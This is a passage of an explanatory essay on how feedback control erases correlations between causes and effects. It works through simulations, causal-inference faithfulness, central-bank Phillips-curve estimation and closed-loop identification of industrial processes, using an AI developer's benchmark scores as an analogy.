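| Lever and outcome | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and outcome | Yes | 0.043 |
| Lever and disturbance | No, only through the outcome | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 as zero, since unrelated signals of this kind can correlate that much by chance. By this standard, variables with a direct causal link show no correlation, while the two without one correlate almost perfectly, which is close to the opposite of what most people would expect.

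The −0.999 results from successful control, because the lever has to be almost exactly the negative of the disturbance to keep the outcome at zero.

The 0.002 is less obvious. With the reference at zero, the equation makes the outcome proportional to the lever's rate of change, and a quantity that stays within bounds has no long-run correlation with its own rate of change. For example, days are about 12 hours long in both March and September, but they are getting longer in one month and shorter in the other, so over a whole year day length does not correlate with the direction of change. Kennaway proves this in one line of calculus. The integral of x·dx/dt over a period is half the change in x², which is zero if x ends where it started.

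Even a better statistical measure than correlation may miss the link if measurements are widely spaced. Kennaway considers a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. If someone measures both very often, a plot of one against the other shows smooth curves, which clearly indicate a connection. But if the voltage varies randomly and the measurements are too far apart, the plot is a shapeless cloud, and no statistical measure can recover the connection from it. This may matter for AI, because major releases are often months apart. If a developer makes most of its adjustments between releases, its published scores are too far apart in the same way.

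In a second simulation, the reference also moved at random, independently of the disturbance. The outcome then had a correlation of 0.998 with the reference and −0.031 with the disturbance. The lever correlated with almost everything except the gap, which is the only thing it responds to. If a company behaved like this and sometimes aimed for faster progress, perhaps because a rival had pulled ahead, its scores would follow its targets. A researcher would find that the targets explained nearly all the variation in scores and that general research explained almost none.

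Measuring more of the causes helps little. The outcome is the sum of the lever and the disturbance, so someone who measured both perfectly could reconstruct it. Kennaway then split the disturbance into a measured part and an independent unmeasured part, which accounted for a tenth of its variance. The correlation between the outcome and the sum of the measured causes fell from 1 to 0.132, so the measured causes explained less than 2% of the outcome's variation. The unmeasured part was a small share of the disturbance, but it varied about seven times as much as the outcome, because the controller had removed nearly all of the outcome's variation. Better control would remove even more of that variation, and the measured causes would then explain even less of what remained.

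These are simulations of idealised systems, so they show what a fast, strong controller does to the data but not how many real systems have one.

### No causation without correlation

Kennaway challenged a common assumption in causal inference, the study of how to work out causes from data. Researchers in this field draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, then ask which diagrams fit the correlations they observe. To do this, they usually need two assumptions. The first is the causal Markov condition, which is that if two things correlate, one causes the other or they have a common cause. Kennaway sums this up as "no correlation without causation". The second, which Kennaway challenged, is faithfulness, or "no causation without correlation". More exactly, two variables are independent, perhaps after accounting for others, only where the diagram requires it. A method that assumes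 faithfulness will leave out the arrow between general research and score growth if it finds no relation between them.

Faithfulness can fail. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of someone who exercises to burn calories but gets hungry and eats more. Suppose an hour of exercise directly changes the person's calorie balance by α and changes their hunger by β, and each unit of hunger changes the balance by γ. The total effect of exercise on the balance is α + βγ, so if α equals −βγ, exercise has no net effect even though it burns calories.

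The standard defence is that such a coincidence is extremely unlikely. *When Dependence Disappears*, a paper on the philosophy of causal discovery, traces this defence to the philosopher Peter Spirtes and colleagues. If α, β and γ could have any values within some range, the combinations that cancel exactly would make up an infinitely thin slice of the possibilities, so the chance of getting one would be zero. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) replies that evolved systems often have mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium, which makes balanced values far more likely than others.

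A more basic reason the defence fails for a control loop is that nobody has to match any numbers. In Kennaway's system with a constant disturbance, the lever moves until it equals r − d. Doubling the gain gets it there sooner, and changing the disturbance changes where it stops, but the outcome returns to the reference either way. The correlation is missing because of how the system works, so changing almost any number in the system won't restore it.

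Weinberger illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A city improves its roads, expects people to drive faster and have more fatal accidents, and hires just enough police officers to prevent the increase. If the planners choose the number of officers in advance, the two effects cancel only when their forecast is exactly right. But if they watch the number of deaths and hire more officers whenever it goes up, they don't need a forecast. Similarly, a developer that watches a benchmark score doesn't need to know how much general research is contributing, or even that research has slowed down.

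Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, agree that cancellation is unlikely in a randomly chosen model, but consider it "very likely" in practice because of control systems. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, showed that when a variable responds briefly to a lasting change and then returns to its old value, standard algorithms for inferring causes can draw arrows pointing the wrong way, which can be worse than missing an arrow. They tested a model of protein signalling in simulations and against real measurements, and suggest that this behaviour may explain why the algorithms' output sometimes disagrees with what biologists believe about those proteins.

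Exact independence is probably rare, since most real controllers leave a small gap. But *When Dependence Disappears* argues that researchers always have limited data, and that a relation too weak to detect causes the same errors as no relation at all. The analyst who needs 800 releases has this problem.

Weinberger is less worried about the consequences. In a room with a working thermostat, turning on an oven raises the temperature for a while but does not affect it in the long run. A model of the long-run temperature that leaves out the oven is therefore correct. This seems right as long as the thermostat keeps working, but a forecaster also has to consider what happens if it stops. In the benchmark example, a model that omits general research would predict the rise quite well for five releases and then fail badly.

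### Pushing on the variable

Watching a regulated variable reveals little about its causes, so the obvious alternative is to disturb it. Kennaway describes a way to do this called the test for the controlled variable, which comes from William Powers's work on behaviour. The experimenter picks a disturbance that should affect the variable through a known mechanism, works out how large the effect should be if nothing resists it, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than expected, something may be controlling it. The experimenter then looks for anything else that changed in the opposite direction, which may be the lever.

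We have to look for a lever because things can also stay still without being regulated. A nail holds a picture in place without responding to anything. A ball at the bottom of a bowl resists a push, but it stays displaced as long as the push lasts, and no energy source works to bring it back. With a thermostat, by contrast, the furnace visibly burns more or less fuel to keep the temperature steady.

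According to *To Mix or Not To Mix*, a paper on evaluating psychological therapies, the test fails if the person does nothing to remove the effect of the disturbance. The hypothesis was then wrong, and the researcher needs a new one. The test has been most popular among psychologists who think of behaviour as control. *Living Control Systems*, a paper on honey bees, gives the example of the knee-jerk reflex, in which a doctor's hammer stretches a thigh muscle and the kick that follows counteracts the stretch.

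For the invented developer, the test gives the size of the gain as well as a yes or no. The slowdown in general research should have reduced the rise by 6 points per release, but reduced it by only 0.6. The ratio of expected to observed effect is 10, which equals 1 + k, so the gain k is 9. An outsider can't order a company to do less research, and would have to wait for an outside event, such as a chip shortage, whose effect on progress can be estimated independently. That estimate would be the hard part, because a smaller effect than expected might mean that the company compensated, or just that the expectation was too high.

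A test can also confuse an experimenter who doesn't know what the controller measures. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat warms it, so the furnace cuts back and the rest of the room gets colder. Someone who noticed that the furnace burns less when the candle is lit might look for a candle detector, but the thermostat measures only its own temperature. Similarly, if an easy way to raise a benchmark score appeared, a developer aiming for a fixed rise might put less effort into other training, and abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover would improve more slowly.

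Another approach is to hold the compensating variable fixed. Mazaheri and colleagues consider a gene A that affects gene C directly and also through gene B, which compensates and keeps C stable. Suppressing A alone leaves C unchanged. But if a researcher also fixes the activity of B so that it can't compensate, suppressing A changes C, which reveals the causal link. They conclude that researchers should rely first on interventions like this and only then on correlations in passive data. Their mathematics excludes causal loops, so it doesn't directly cover a thermostat, but the same idea works there. If the furnace is locked at a constant output, the room's temperature follows the weather. Similarly, a developer could train a model without the targeted effort and see how much the score still rises. Industrial engineers face a similar problem because they often have to study a process while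 a controller is running it.

Experimenters learn less by setting the regulated variable itself to a chosen value. Kennaway points out that they either overpower the controller, which puts the system in an abnormal state, or fail to set the value and only add another disturbance.

### When the pattern changes

All of this depends on the controller being strong and fast enough. With a gain of 1 instead of 9, the slowdown in general research would have cut the rise from 9 points per release to 6, a drop most people would notice. James Watt's steam engine governor, Weinberger's main example, is an intermediate case. Its spinning balls close the steam valve as the engine speeds up. The governor absorbs brief changes in workload, but a lasting change alters the engine's speed.

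A very high gain doesn't solve the problem either, because most systems take time to respond. In Åström and Murray's textbook example, raising the gain reduces the remaining gap but also makes the outcome oscillate, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Kennaway's first system stays stable only if its gain is below roughly one divided by the delay, so a controller that receives information later must respond less strongly.

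A delayed correction also leaves evidence that an observer can use. Suppose the developer can adjust its targeted effort only once per release, and each time adds enough to make up the whole shortfall from the previous release. General research contributes 8 points and targeted effort 2, so the score rises by 10. If research's contribution then drops to 2 points and stays there, the score rises by only 4 at the next release. The developer adds the missing 6 points, and the rise returns to 10 at the following release. The single 4-point rise is a strong clue that something changed, but a forecaster who fits a line through several years of releases might dismiss it as an outlier.

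The same developer would make the score's gains more uneven if research's contribution kept changing. Suppose research contributed 8 points and 2 points in alternate releases. The developer's correction would always arrive one release late, adding 8 points when research added 8 and 2 when research added 2, so the gains would alternate between 16 and 4 points. With targeted effort fixed at 5 points, they would have alternated between 13 and 7. Johansson's university course, *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, makes the general point that feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies and can amplify them at others.

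Kennaway also tried disturbances that changed about ten times faster than the controller could respond. The pattern of correlations was completely different but still did not match the causal links. In the simplest system, the lever still had no correlation with the outcome, for the same reason as before. The outcome would mostly follow the disturbance because the lever hardly had time to move. If a developer needs a year to redirect its training, a sudden research setback should therefore show up in the scores, while a decline over several years could stay hidden until targeted effort reached its limit.

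## Monetary policy: when success removes the evidence

Central banks have faced this problem for decades. Most try to keep inflation near a target, often 2% a year, by raising interest rates when prices rise too fast and cutting them when the economy is weak. Inflation is the regulated variable, the target is the reference, and the interest rate is the main lever. Disturbances include oil prices, wars and swings in consumer confidence. Economists want to know how strongly each disturbance affects inflation, but much of their data comes from periods when a central bank was trying to cancel those effects.

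### Friedman's thermostat and Rowe's driver

In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Milton Friedman praised the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for getting inflation under control. He wrote that a chart of US inflation before the mid-1980s looked like the temperature in a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate. Afterwards, it looked like the temperature in the same room with a reasonably good thermostat that someone was gradually turning down.

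Friedman explained the improvement with the equation MV = Py. M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (how often each dollar is spent in a year), P is the price level and y is the economy's output. To keep P steady, the Fed has to adjust M to offset changes in V and y. Velocity rose until 1997 and then fell. The Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and raised it to 7.5% during the fall. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable even though money growth more than doubled.

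Friedman thought the Fed had learned to control inflation, mainly because economists had given up a mistaken theory. He did not discuss how this success affects statistics, but the Canadian economist Nick Rowe did in a 2010 blog post. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes Rowe's example of a house with an oil furnace and a good thermostat. As in Kennaway's simulations, oil use rises as the outdoor temperature falls, and neither correlates with the indoor temperature. One econometrician concludes that burning oil makes the weather colder. Another concludes that warm weather reduces oil use and does nothing else. They agree that neither oil use nor the weather affects the indoor temperature, so they switch off the furnace to save money.

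Rowe also described a driver keeping a steady speed on a hilly road, in a passage that Washington Monthly reprinted. A passenger who knows nothing about cars would conclude that neither the accelerator pedal nor the hills affect speed. Rowe argued that including both in a regression doesn't help, because a perfect driver's pedal movements match the hills exactly and no statistical method can separate their effects. In Rowe's view, watching a worse driver doesn't help either, because the changes in speed reflect only the driver's misjudgments. A driver who underestimates hills presses the pedal too little on the way up, so the car slows whenever the pedal goes down. The effect of hills becomes visible when one is so steep that the car slows even with the pedal on the floor.

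Rowe was too pessimistic about bad drivers. Let s be the car's speed relative to the driver's target, g the push from the engine and h the pull of the hill, so that s = g − h. If the driver always supplies 80% of the push that the hill requires, then g = 0.8h. The pedal still moves in exact proportion to the hill, so Rowe is right. But suppose instead that g = h + e, where e is a random twitch of the driver's foot. A regression on both pedal and hill then recovers the true equation, because the twitches move the pedal independently of the hills. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* reports a related result by the economist Levis Kochin that random errors in setting the lever produce a positive correlation between lever and goal, while caution about a lever of uncertain strength produces a negative one.

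The statistical argument is much older than Rowe's post. Goldfeld and Blinder (1972), in *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, credit it to a 1963 paper by John Kareken and Robert Solow. Goldfeld and Blinder were responding to Leonall Andersen and Jerry Jordan of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who had regressed national income directly on measures of monetary and fiscal policy and found a strong effect of money and a weak effect of government budgets. Goldfeld and Blinder showed that if both authorities respond to the economy, such a regression will typically show a small, statistically insignificant effect for an authority that stabilises well and a large effect for one that stabilises badly. The St. Louis result could therefore mean that money matters more, or that budget policymakers had stabilised the economy better.

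Goldfeld and Blinder also identified a method that the problem hardly affects. Economists can estimate a separate equation for each part of an economy, such as one for how much households spend out of each extra dollar of income, and then combine the equations to calculate a policy's effect. In simulations of an economy resembling the United States between 1954 and 1966, policy responses barely biased these estimates, partly because few of the equations contained policy variables.

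If the government also adjusts its spending to keep national income near a target, a central bank that ignores this will overestimate its own effect on income, even if it has measured household spending correctly. Suppose households spend half of every extra dollar, so that a dollar of new investment eventually raises national income by 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 dollars. If the government cuts its spending by 50 cents for each dollar by which income exceeds the target, the same investment raises income by only 1/(1 − 0.5 + 0.5), or 1 dollar.

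A central bank's goals are also hard to infer from correlations. In the United States, money growth tended to be higher after high inflation and lower after high unemployment between 1959 and 1972, and the pattern reversed between 1973 and 1984. *The Illusion of Stabilization Policy?* shows that a central bank concerned only with inflation could produce either pattern, so the reversal need not mean that the Fed began to fight inflation and unemployment only in the second period.

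### Goodhart, Lucas and the thermostat

The thermostat problem is easy to confuse with two other famous warnings about economic data, which date from 1975 and 1976.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers try to use it for control. He was writing about British monetary policy, and people later extended the remark to targets of every kind, including benchmarks. For example, under a scheme known as the "corset", the Bank of England at times between 1973 and 1980 penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by helping customers lend to each other through bills that the banks guaranteed, which did not count as deposits. Measured money growth slowed, but much of the credit still existed. When the scheme ended, business returned to the banks' books and measured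 money jumped.

This was not a thermostat problem, because nobody had stabilised British inflation, which ranged from about 8% to 24% in those years. It also did not depend on the public's expectations about future policy, which are central to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique. A broad reading of Lucas would, however, cover the banks' evasions too.

Lucas argued that the equations in economic models describe choices people make under the policies they expect. When policy changes, people choose differently and the estimated relations shift, so equations fitted under the old policy can't reliably predict the effects of a new one. The clearest cases are the ends of hyperinflations, which Thomas Sargent studied in 1982. German prices rose several-hundredfold in October 1923 alone, but stabilised within weeks after the government introduced a new currency in November and limited how much of it the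 state could borrow. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, note that hyperinflations end far too quickly for unemployment to explain, and attribute these endings to a sudden fall in expected inflation. The German government had not been guiding policy by a proxy that then became unreliable, as in Goodhart's law, nor had it been holding inflation steady.

The thermostat problem can arise even if the measure remains accurate and people behave as before. In Rowe's house, the thermometer works and burning oil still produces heat. The correlation between oil burned and indoor temperature disappears only because the thermostat keeps the temperature steady.

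Economists often disagree about which of these happened. The link between money and inflation in the United States broke down in the early 1980s. *Monetary Policy Without Quantity Variables* (1988) found that several kinds of statistical test no longer supported basing policy on the quantity of money once the data included those years. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* interprets the breakdown as a sign of better policy. Hetzel (2025), in *Making Milton Friedman's Monetarism Relevant Again*, attributes it to the measure of money used, M1, which counts cash and easily spent bank deposits. When the economy weakened and market interest rates fell, banks were slow to cut the rates they paid on deposits, so savers moved money into banks. This increased M1, even though the savers did not plan to spend the money soon.

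A central bank acting as a thermostat would also make money grow faster in a weak economy, so that fact alone can't show which explanation is right. But Hetzel's explanation fits the early 1980s better. US inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, during a deep recession, which hardly looks like a central bank holding inflation steady.

### A Phillips curve with the wrong slope

The Phillips curve is the relation between inflation and how busy the economy is. When demand is high, workers can ask for higher wages and companies for higher prices, so inflation should rise. In recent decades the relation has looked so weak that some economists said it no longer existed. In *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019), Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro showed that good monetary policy could make the relation look weak even if it was as strong as ever.

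In a simple version of their model, the Phillips curve is

π = κx + u

Here π is inflation measured from its target, and x is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The slope κ is what economists want to know. The term u is a supply shock, such as an oil shortage, that raises prices at any given level of output. The central bank dislikes both inflation away from target and output away from its sustainable level, so it chooses x to minimise

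π² + λx²

where λ is the weight it puts on output. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (κx + u)² + λx². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to x is zero, so 2κ(κx + u) + 2λx = 0. Since κx + u is just π, this simplifies to

π = −(λ/κ)x

Suppose κ is 0.5 and λ is 0.25. An oil shortage would push inflation 2 points above target if the bank did nothing. The bank's best response is to reduce output to 2% below the sustainable level, which lowers inflation to 1 point above target. If a fall in oil prices instead takes 2 points off inflation, the bank's best response raises output to 2% above the sustainable level and leaves inflation 1 point below target. An economist who plots inflation against output will find a perfect line with a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5.

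Changes in demand leave no trace in this model. A wave of consumer confidence pushes output and inflation up together, so the bank can cancel both effects by raising interest rates. Yet these are the changes that would have revealed the true slope. The observed slope depends on the bank's preferences as well as on κ. If λ were 0.5, the same economy would show a slope of −1. If the bank cared only about inflation, λ would be zero and the plot would be flat. *A hand on the thermostat* (RDJ, 2017) quotes a 2013 post in which Rowe made this point about Canada. The Bank of Canada tries to keep inflation at 2%, so a plot of inflation against anything else should be flat, apart from the Bank's mistakes.

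Real central banks, however, make plenty of mistakes and respond late. Friedman thought money growth took about two years to have much effect on prices, and a change in demand can move output and inflation together in the meantime. Suppose the bank in the example misses its chosen output gap by a random amount unrelated to supply shocks. The slope an economist would find then depends on how much these errors vary compared with the supply shocks.

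| Variance of the bank's errors, relative to supply shocks | Observed slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| ¼ | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.50 |
| 3 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 9 | +0.40 | +0.50 |

Some correlation can survive, but it does not give the true slope, and it can be exactly zero even when the bank makes large errors. The plot comes close to the true slope only when errors dominate, and by then the bank is barely regulating inflation. This weakens the claim that policy always erases correlations, but κ still can't be read reliably off the data.

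Measuring supply shocks directly would help only if the bank also made errors. In the perfect case, x is always −u, so the effects of output can't be separated from those of supply shocks, just as the effects of the pedal can't be separated from those of the hills in Rowe's example.

### Looking where national policy cannot reach

A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a recession in a single region. In a lecture, Hazell's co-author Emi Nakamura (2022) considers a recession that hits Texas but not Illinois, and asks how much inflation falls in Texas relative to Illinois. The Fed's response affects both states, so most of it drops out of the comparison.

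Official price indexes did not exist for individual states, so Hazell and colleagues built them for 1978 to 2018 from the prices that government staff collect in shops. They focused on things people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because a company that sells a product nationwide may charge the same price in booming and depressed states. They then estimated how a state's inflation over a year varied with its unemployment at the start of that year, adding adjustments one by one. Their κ refers to unemployment instead of the output gap, with the sign reversed, so a positive κ still means a stronger economy raises inflation.

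| What the estimate adjusts for | Change in yearly inflation if unemployment is 1 point higher | Estimate of κ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.10 points | −0.0037 |
| Lasting differences between states | −0.02 points | 0.0003 |
| Also anything that affects all states at once | −0.11 points | 0.0062 |
| Also local causes of unemployment, by using only outside demand for a state's products | −0.34 points | 0.0062 |

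Without adjustments, higher unemployment goes with higher inflation, the opposite of the expected relation. The expected one appears clearly only when the researchers remove everything that all states share, including national interest rates. The last row uses changes in national demand for products that some states make more of than others. An oil boom, for example, raises demand for restaurant meals in Texas. The inflation figures are much larger than κ because κ measures the effect of a single quarter's unemployment, but unemployment usually lasts and businesses consider future conditions when they set prices.

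The comparison between states corrects for more than the thermostat problem. It also removes changes in what the whole country expects of the Fed, which are Lucas's concern. Hazell and colleagues think these mattered a great deal in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker's Fed raised interest rates sharply to bring inflation down. Expected long-run inflation fell by about 4 points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in core inflation, a measure that leaves out food and energy. In national data, each extra point of unemployment went with a year-to-year fall in inflation of 0.67 points from 1960 to 1983, but only 0.03 points after 2000. The comparison between states shows a much smaller change, with the curve about half as steep after 1990 as before.

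The method's estimates would be wrong if states with rising unemployment also tended to suffer local supply shocks. Comparing states also can't detect an effect that is the same in every state, so calculating a national slope requires a model. But the basic idea applies to other regulated variables. A developer that steers a single overall score may leave differences between individual skills uncorrected, and those differences could reveal causes that don't show up in the overall score.

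### Using the central bank's own surprises

Another solution is to find interest-rate changes that were not responses to the economy. Christina and David Romer (2004) collected the changes that the Fed intended at its policy meetings between 1969 and 1996, then subtracted the part of each change that the Fed's own forecasts of output, inflation and unemployment would predict. The remainder should be mostly unrelated to the state of the economy. It might reflect a change of personnel or the views of a particular chair. The Romers found that an unexpected rise of one percentage point reduced industrial production by about 4% within two years, much more than simpler methods had suggested.

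Other researchers use financial markets to identify Fed surprises. Traders bet on future interest rates, and prices just before an announcement already reflect what they know about the economy. If prices jump in the half hour around the announcement, the Fed has probably surprised traders. However, a surprise rate increase may also suggest to them that the Fed knows something good about the economy, in which case the surprise does not isolate the effect of the increase itself.

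Economists can then estimate the Phillips curve by comparing a surprise's effect on inflation with its effect on output. In the example above, an error that raises output by 1% raises inflation by half a point, which gives the true slope of 0.5. *Identifying Modern Macro Equations with Old Shocks* (Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters, 2020) used monetary surprises this way and concluded that conventional methods substantially underestimate the slope.

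Better policy also makes this method harder to use. Valerie Ramey pointed out in a 2016 survey that central banks now respond to the economy so systematically that true surprises have become rare. Researchers therefore rely heavily on older data, from when the Fed was more erratic, and have to assume that the economy still works in much the same way.

### Why a useful indicator can look useless

Central banks watch hundreds of indicators, such as wage surveys and commodity prices. Michael Woodford argued in 1994 that past success in predicting inflation is a poor basis for choosing between them, because an indicator's forecasting record depends on how the central bank used it.

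Suppose inflation would differ from its target by z + ε if the bank did nothing, where z is the reading of a wage survey and ε is luck. The survey reading has a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck has a standard deviation of 1. If the bank ignores the survey, the survey explains 80% of the variation in inflation. If the bank makes perfect use of the survey, it cancels z and leaves only ε, so the survey explains none of the variation. If a researcher then persuades the bank to stop using the survey, the standard deviation of inflation rises from 1 point to 2.2.

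An indicator can also forecast well because a bank misuses it. If the bank responds to the survey 50% more strongly than it should, inflation differs from target by −0.5z + ε. The survey then explains half of the variation in inflation, and high readings predict low inflation.

In a 2017 paper, Stephen Cecchetti and colleagues found that unemployment and expected inflation add little to forecasts of US inflation once a forecaster knows its trend, and suggested that policymakers look at a broader range of factors. RDJ replied that the Fed watches both indicators and acts on them, so they should predict little if the Fed acts well. Their weak predictions don't prove that the indicators are useful, since a useless indicator would also predict little. Similarly, a small internal test that used to predict an AI developer's benchmark scores may stop doing so because the developer now fixes the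 problems it reveals.

Ben Bernanke and Woodford extended the argument in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Some economists had proposed that central banks simply adjust interest rates until private forecasters expect inflation to be on target. If that worked perfectly, every forecast would equal the target, and the bank could learn nothing about the economy from the forecasts. Forecasters would also have no reason to do costly research, since they could just repeat the target. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts can be useful, but that a central bank still needs its own model of the economy.

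### The inflation of 2021–2023

After decades of fairly steady prices, inflation in the United States passed 5% in mid-2021 and peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it by more than five percentage points in 16 months. Inflation had fallen to 3% by June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4%. For those who thought monetary policy had hidden the Phillips curve, this was a rare chance to see a large disturbance that the Fed had not offset in time.

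Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard (2023), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, attributed most of the initial surge in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods, such as cars. The overheated labour market contributed little at first, though they expected its effects to last longer. In the simple model, such shortages are mostly supply shocks, which make the observed slope misleading. Researchers therefore can't estimate the slope from national data for the period unless they can separate supply from demand.

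Comparing cities is one way to do that. Riccardo Cerrato and Giulia Gitti (2022) compared US metropolitan areas and estimated that the Phillips curve was more than three times as steep after March 2021 as before the pandemic. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson (2023) proposed that the curve is always steep when there are more vacancies than unemployed people, as there were in 2022, and nearly flat otherwise. If they are right, the curve had looked flat partly because vacancies had rarely exceeded unemployment, and not only because policy had hidden the slope.

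Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier (2025) consider the evidence for such a bend fragile. They argue that supply shocks and the public's rising inflation expectations can explain the surge even if the curve stayed flat. Both sides have only one recent episode to study, and in it shortages, a hiring boom and higher expectations all arrived within about a year.

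## Industrial process control: learning about a process while it is controlled

Factory engineers can often experiment on the processes they control, whereas central banks can't change interest rates at random just to learn from the result. Automatic controllers run chemical plants, paper mills and waterworks, and engineers need to know how strongly each process responds to its valves and heaters, usually so that they can design a better controller. But switching off the old controller for a test may ruin the product or endanger people. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), most closed-loop data, meaning data recorded while the controller is running, probably come from normal operation. Engineers have spent half a century working out when they can learn how a process works from such data, a subject they call closed-loop identification.

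### A tank and its steam valve

Suppose steam heats a tank of chemicals, and a controller opens the steam valve further when the tank is too cold. Let y be the number of degrees by which the tank is warmer than its reference, and u the number of percentage points by which the valve is further open than usual. The simplest description is

y = gu + d

u = −cy

where d is a disturbance, such as a delivery of cold ingredients, c is the controller's gain, and g is the number of degrees that each extra point of valve opening adds. The engineer wants to know g. Suppose it is 2, and c is 3. If cold ingredients alone would cool the tank by 7 degrees, the valve opens by 3 points, which adds 6 degrees, and the tank ends up 1 degree too cold.

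In the plant's records, the tank is 1 degree too cold whenever the valve is 3 points further open than usual, and 1 degree too warm whenever it is 3 points less open. A regression of y on u therefore gives a slope of −0.33 instead of +2, as if steam cooled the tank. The slope is −1/c whatever g is, so it would be the same with the steam pipe disconnected. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, describe this as a general failure of correlation-based methods, which return the inverse of the controller's rule. In Kennaway's simulations, the lever and the outcome hardly correlated because the lever kept moving until the gap was gone. Here the valve's position depends directly on the gap, so the correlation is perfect but describes only the controller.

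The engineer might hope to learn more from how the temperature changes over time. Suppose that, from one minute to the next,

y(t) = a·y(t − 1) + b·u(t − 1) + e(t)

Here a is the share of a temperature gap that would remain after a minute without control, b is the warming that each extra point of valve opening adds within a minute, and e is a new disturbance. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, an extra point that lasts will eventually add 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2 degrees, as before. With a gain of 3, u is −3y, so the equation becomes y(t) = (0.9 − 0.6)·y(t − 1) + e(t), and 30% of any gap remains a minute later. But very different tanks would behave in the same way:

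| Tank | a | b | Gap remaining after a minute, gain 3 | Gap remaining after a minute, gain 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to cool, effective steam | 0.9 | 0.2 | 30% | 70% |
| Faster to cool, weaker steam | 0.6 | 0.1 | 30% | 50% |
| Very fast to cool, no steam | 0.3 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

While the gain stays at 3, more data won't distinguish these tanks, and Gustavsson and colleagues note that knowing the gain doesn't help either. The engineer also can't use the records to check afterwards whether an estimate was right, since a whole family of processes would have produced the same records. The engineer has to know something about the process in advance or change something.

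### Changing the controller or its reference

One solution is to run the controller with a different gain for a while. For the slow tank, the records give a − 3b = 0.3 with a gain of 3 and a − b = 0.7 with a gain of 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b = 0.4, so b is 0.2 and a is 0.9. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two suitably different controllers are enough for any linear process with as many adjustable inputs as measured outputs. The process itself has to stay the same throughout.

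A known delay can also help. Suppose the steam takes an extra minute to reach the tank, so that the temperature depends on where the valve was two minutes ago. With a gain of 3, the equation becomes

y(t) = 0.9·y(t − 1) − 0.6·y(t − 2) + e(t)

The tank's own cooling and the steam now affect the temperature at different times, so a regression on the two earlier temperatures can separate their effects. However, this works only if each minute's disturbance is unrelated to earlier ones. Cold ingredients may keep cooling the tank for several minutes, and the engineer could then mistake part of their effect for the steam's.

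The most direct method is to change the reference at random. Let r be the change in the reference, so that the controller follows the rule u = c(r − y). Combining this with y = gu + d gives

y = (gcr + d)/(1 + gc)

u = c(r − d)/(1 + gc)

Because r is random, it has nothing to do with d. The covariance of y with r, a measure of how the two vary together, is therefore gc·var(r)/(1 + gc), and the covariance of u with r is c·var(r)/(1 + gc). Dividing the first by the second leaves

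g = cov(y, r)/cov(u, r)

For example, raising the reference by 7 degrees opens the valve by 3 points and warms the tank by 6 degrees on average, which gives 6/3, or 2 degrees per point. Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* gives a version of this formula for processes that respond gradually.

Changing the reference doesn't help much if the engineer then ignores it in the analysis. Suppose disturbances would move the uncontrolled tank with a standard deviation of 7 degrees, and the engineer moves the reference with a standard deviation of 4. An ordinary regression of temperature on valve opening would give a slope of only 0.24. The ratio of covariances gives 2 on average, but the engineer needs about 67 independent trials to reduce its standard error to 0.5. If the plant's managers allow a standard deviation of only 1 degree in the reference, the engineer needs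 about 1,070 trials.

Methods of this kind differ in what the engineer has to know. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999), by Urban Forssell and Lennart Ljung, fits the common ones into a single framework. The indirect method uses only the reference and the result, then works backwards using the controller's known rule. In the tank, a 7-degree change in the reference produces a 6-degree change in temperature, so gc/(1 + gc) is 6/7 and gc is 6. Dividing by the controller's gain of 3 gives g = 2. An engineer who wrongly believed the controller's gain was 2 would get g = 3. When control is strong, the indirect method also magnifies small recording errors. If someone recorded a rise of 6.2 degrees instead of 6, the indirect estimate would be 2.6, while dividing the rise by the recorded valve movement would give 2.1.

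*An indirect method for transfer function estimation from closed loop data* (Van den Hof and Schrama, 1992) describes a two-stage method that doesn't require knowledge of the controller. The first stage estimates how much of the valve's movement was caused by reference changes and discards the rest, which is a response to disturbances. The second stage estimates how the process's output depends on the part that was kept. The method recovered the process accurately from 2,048 simulated measurements with heavy noise. A direct method, which treated the data as if there were no controller, did clearly worse.

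That comparison was a little unfair to direct methods, since the one in the simulation used a very simple model of the disturbances. Enqvist explains that a direct method gives correct estimates if the data contain enough independent variation and the model can describe both the process and its disturbances. Under those conditions, its estimates are also usually more precise than those from the alternatives. In practice, engineers often understand the process much better than the disturbances.

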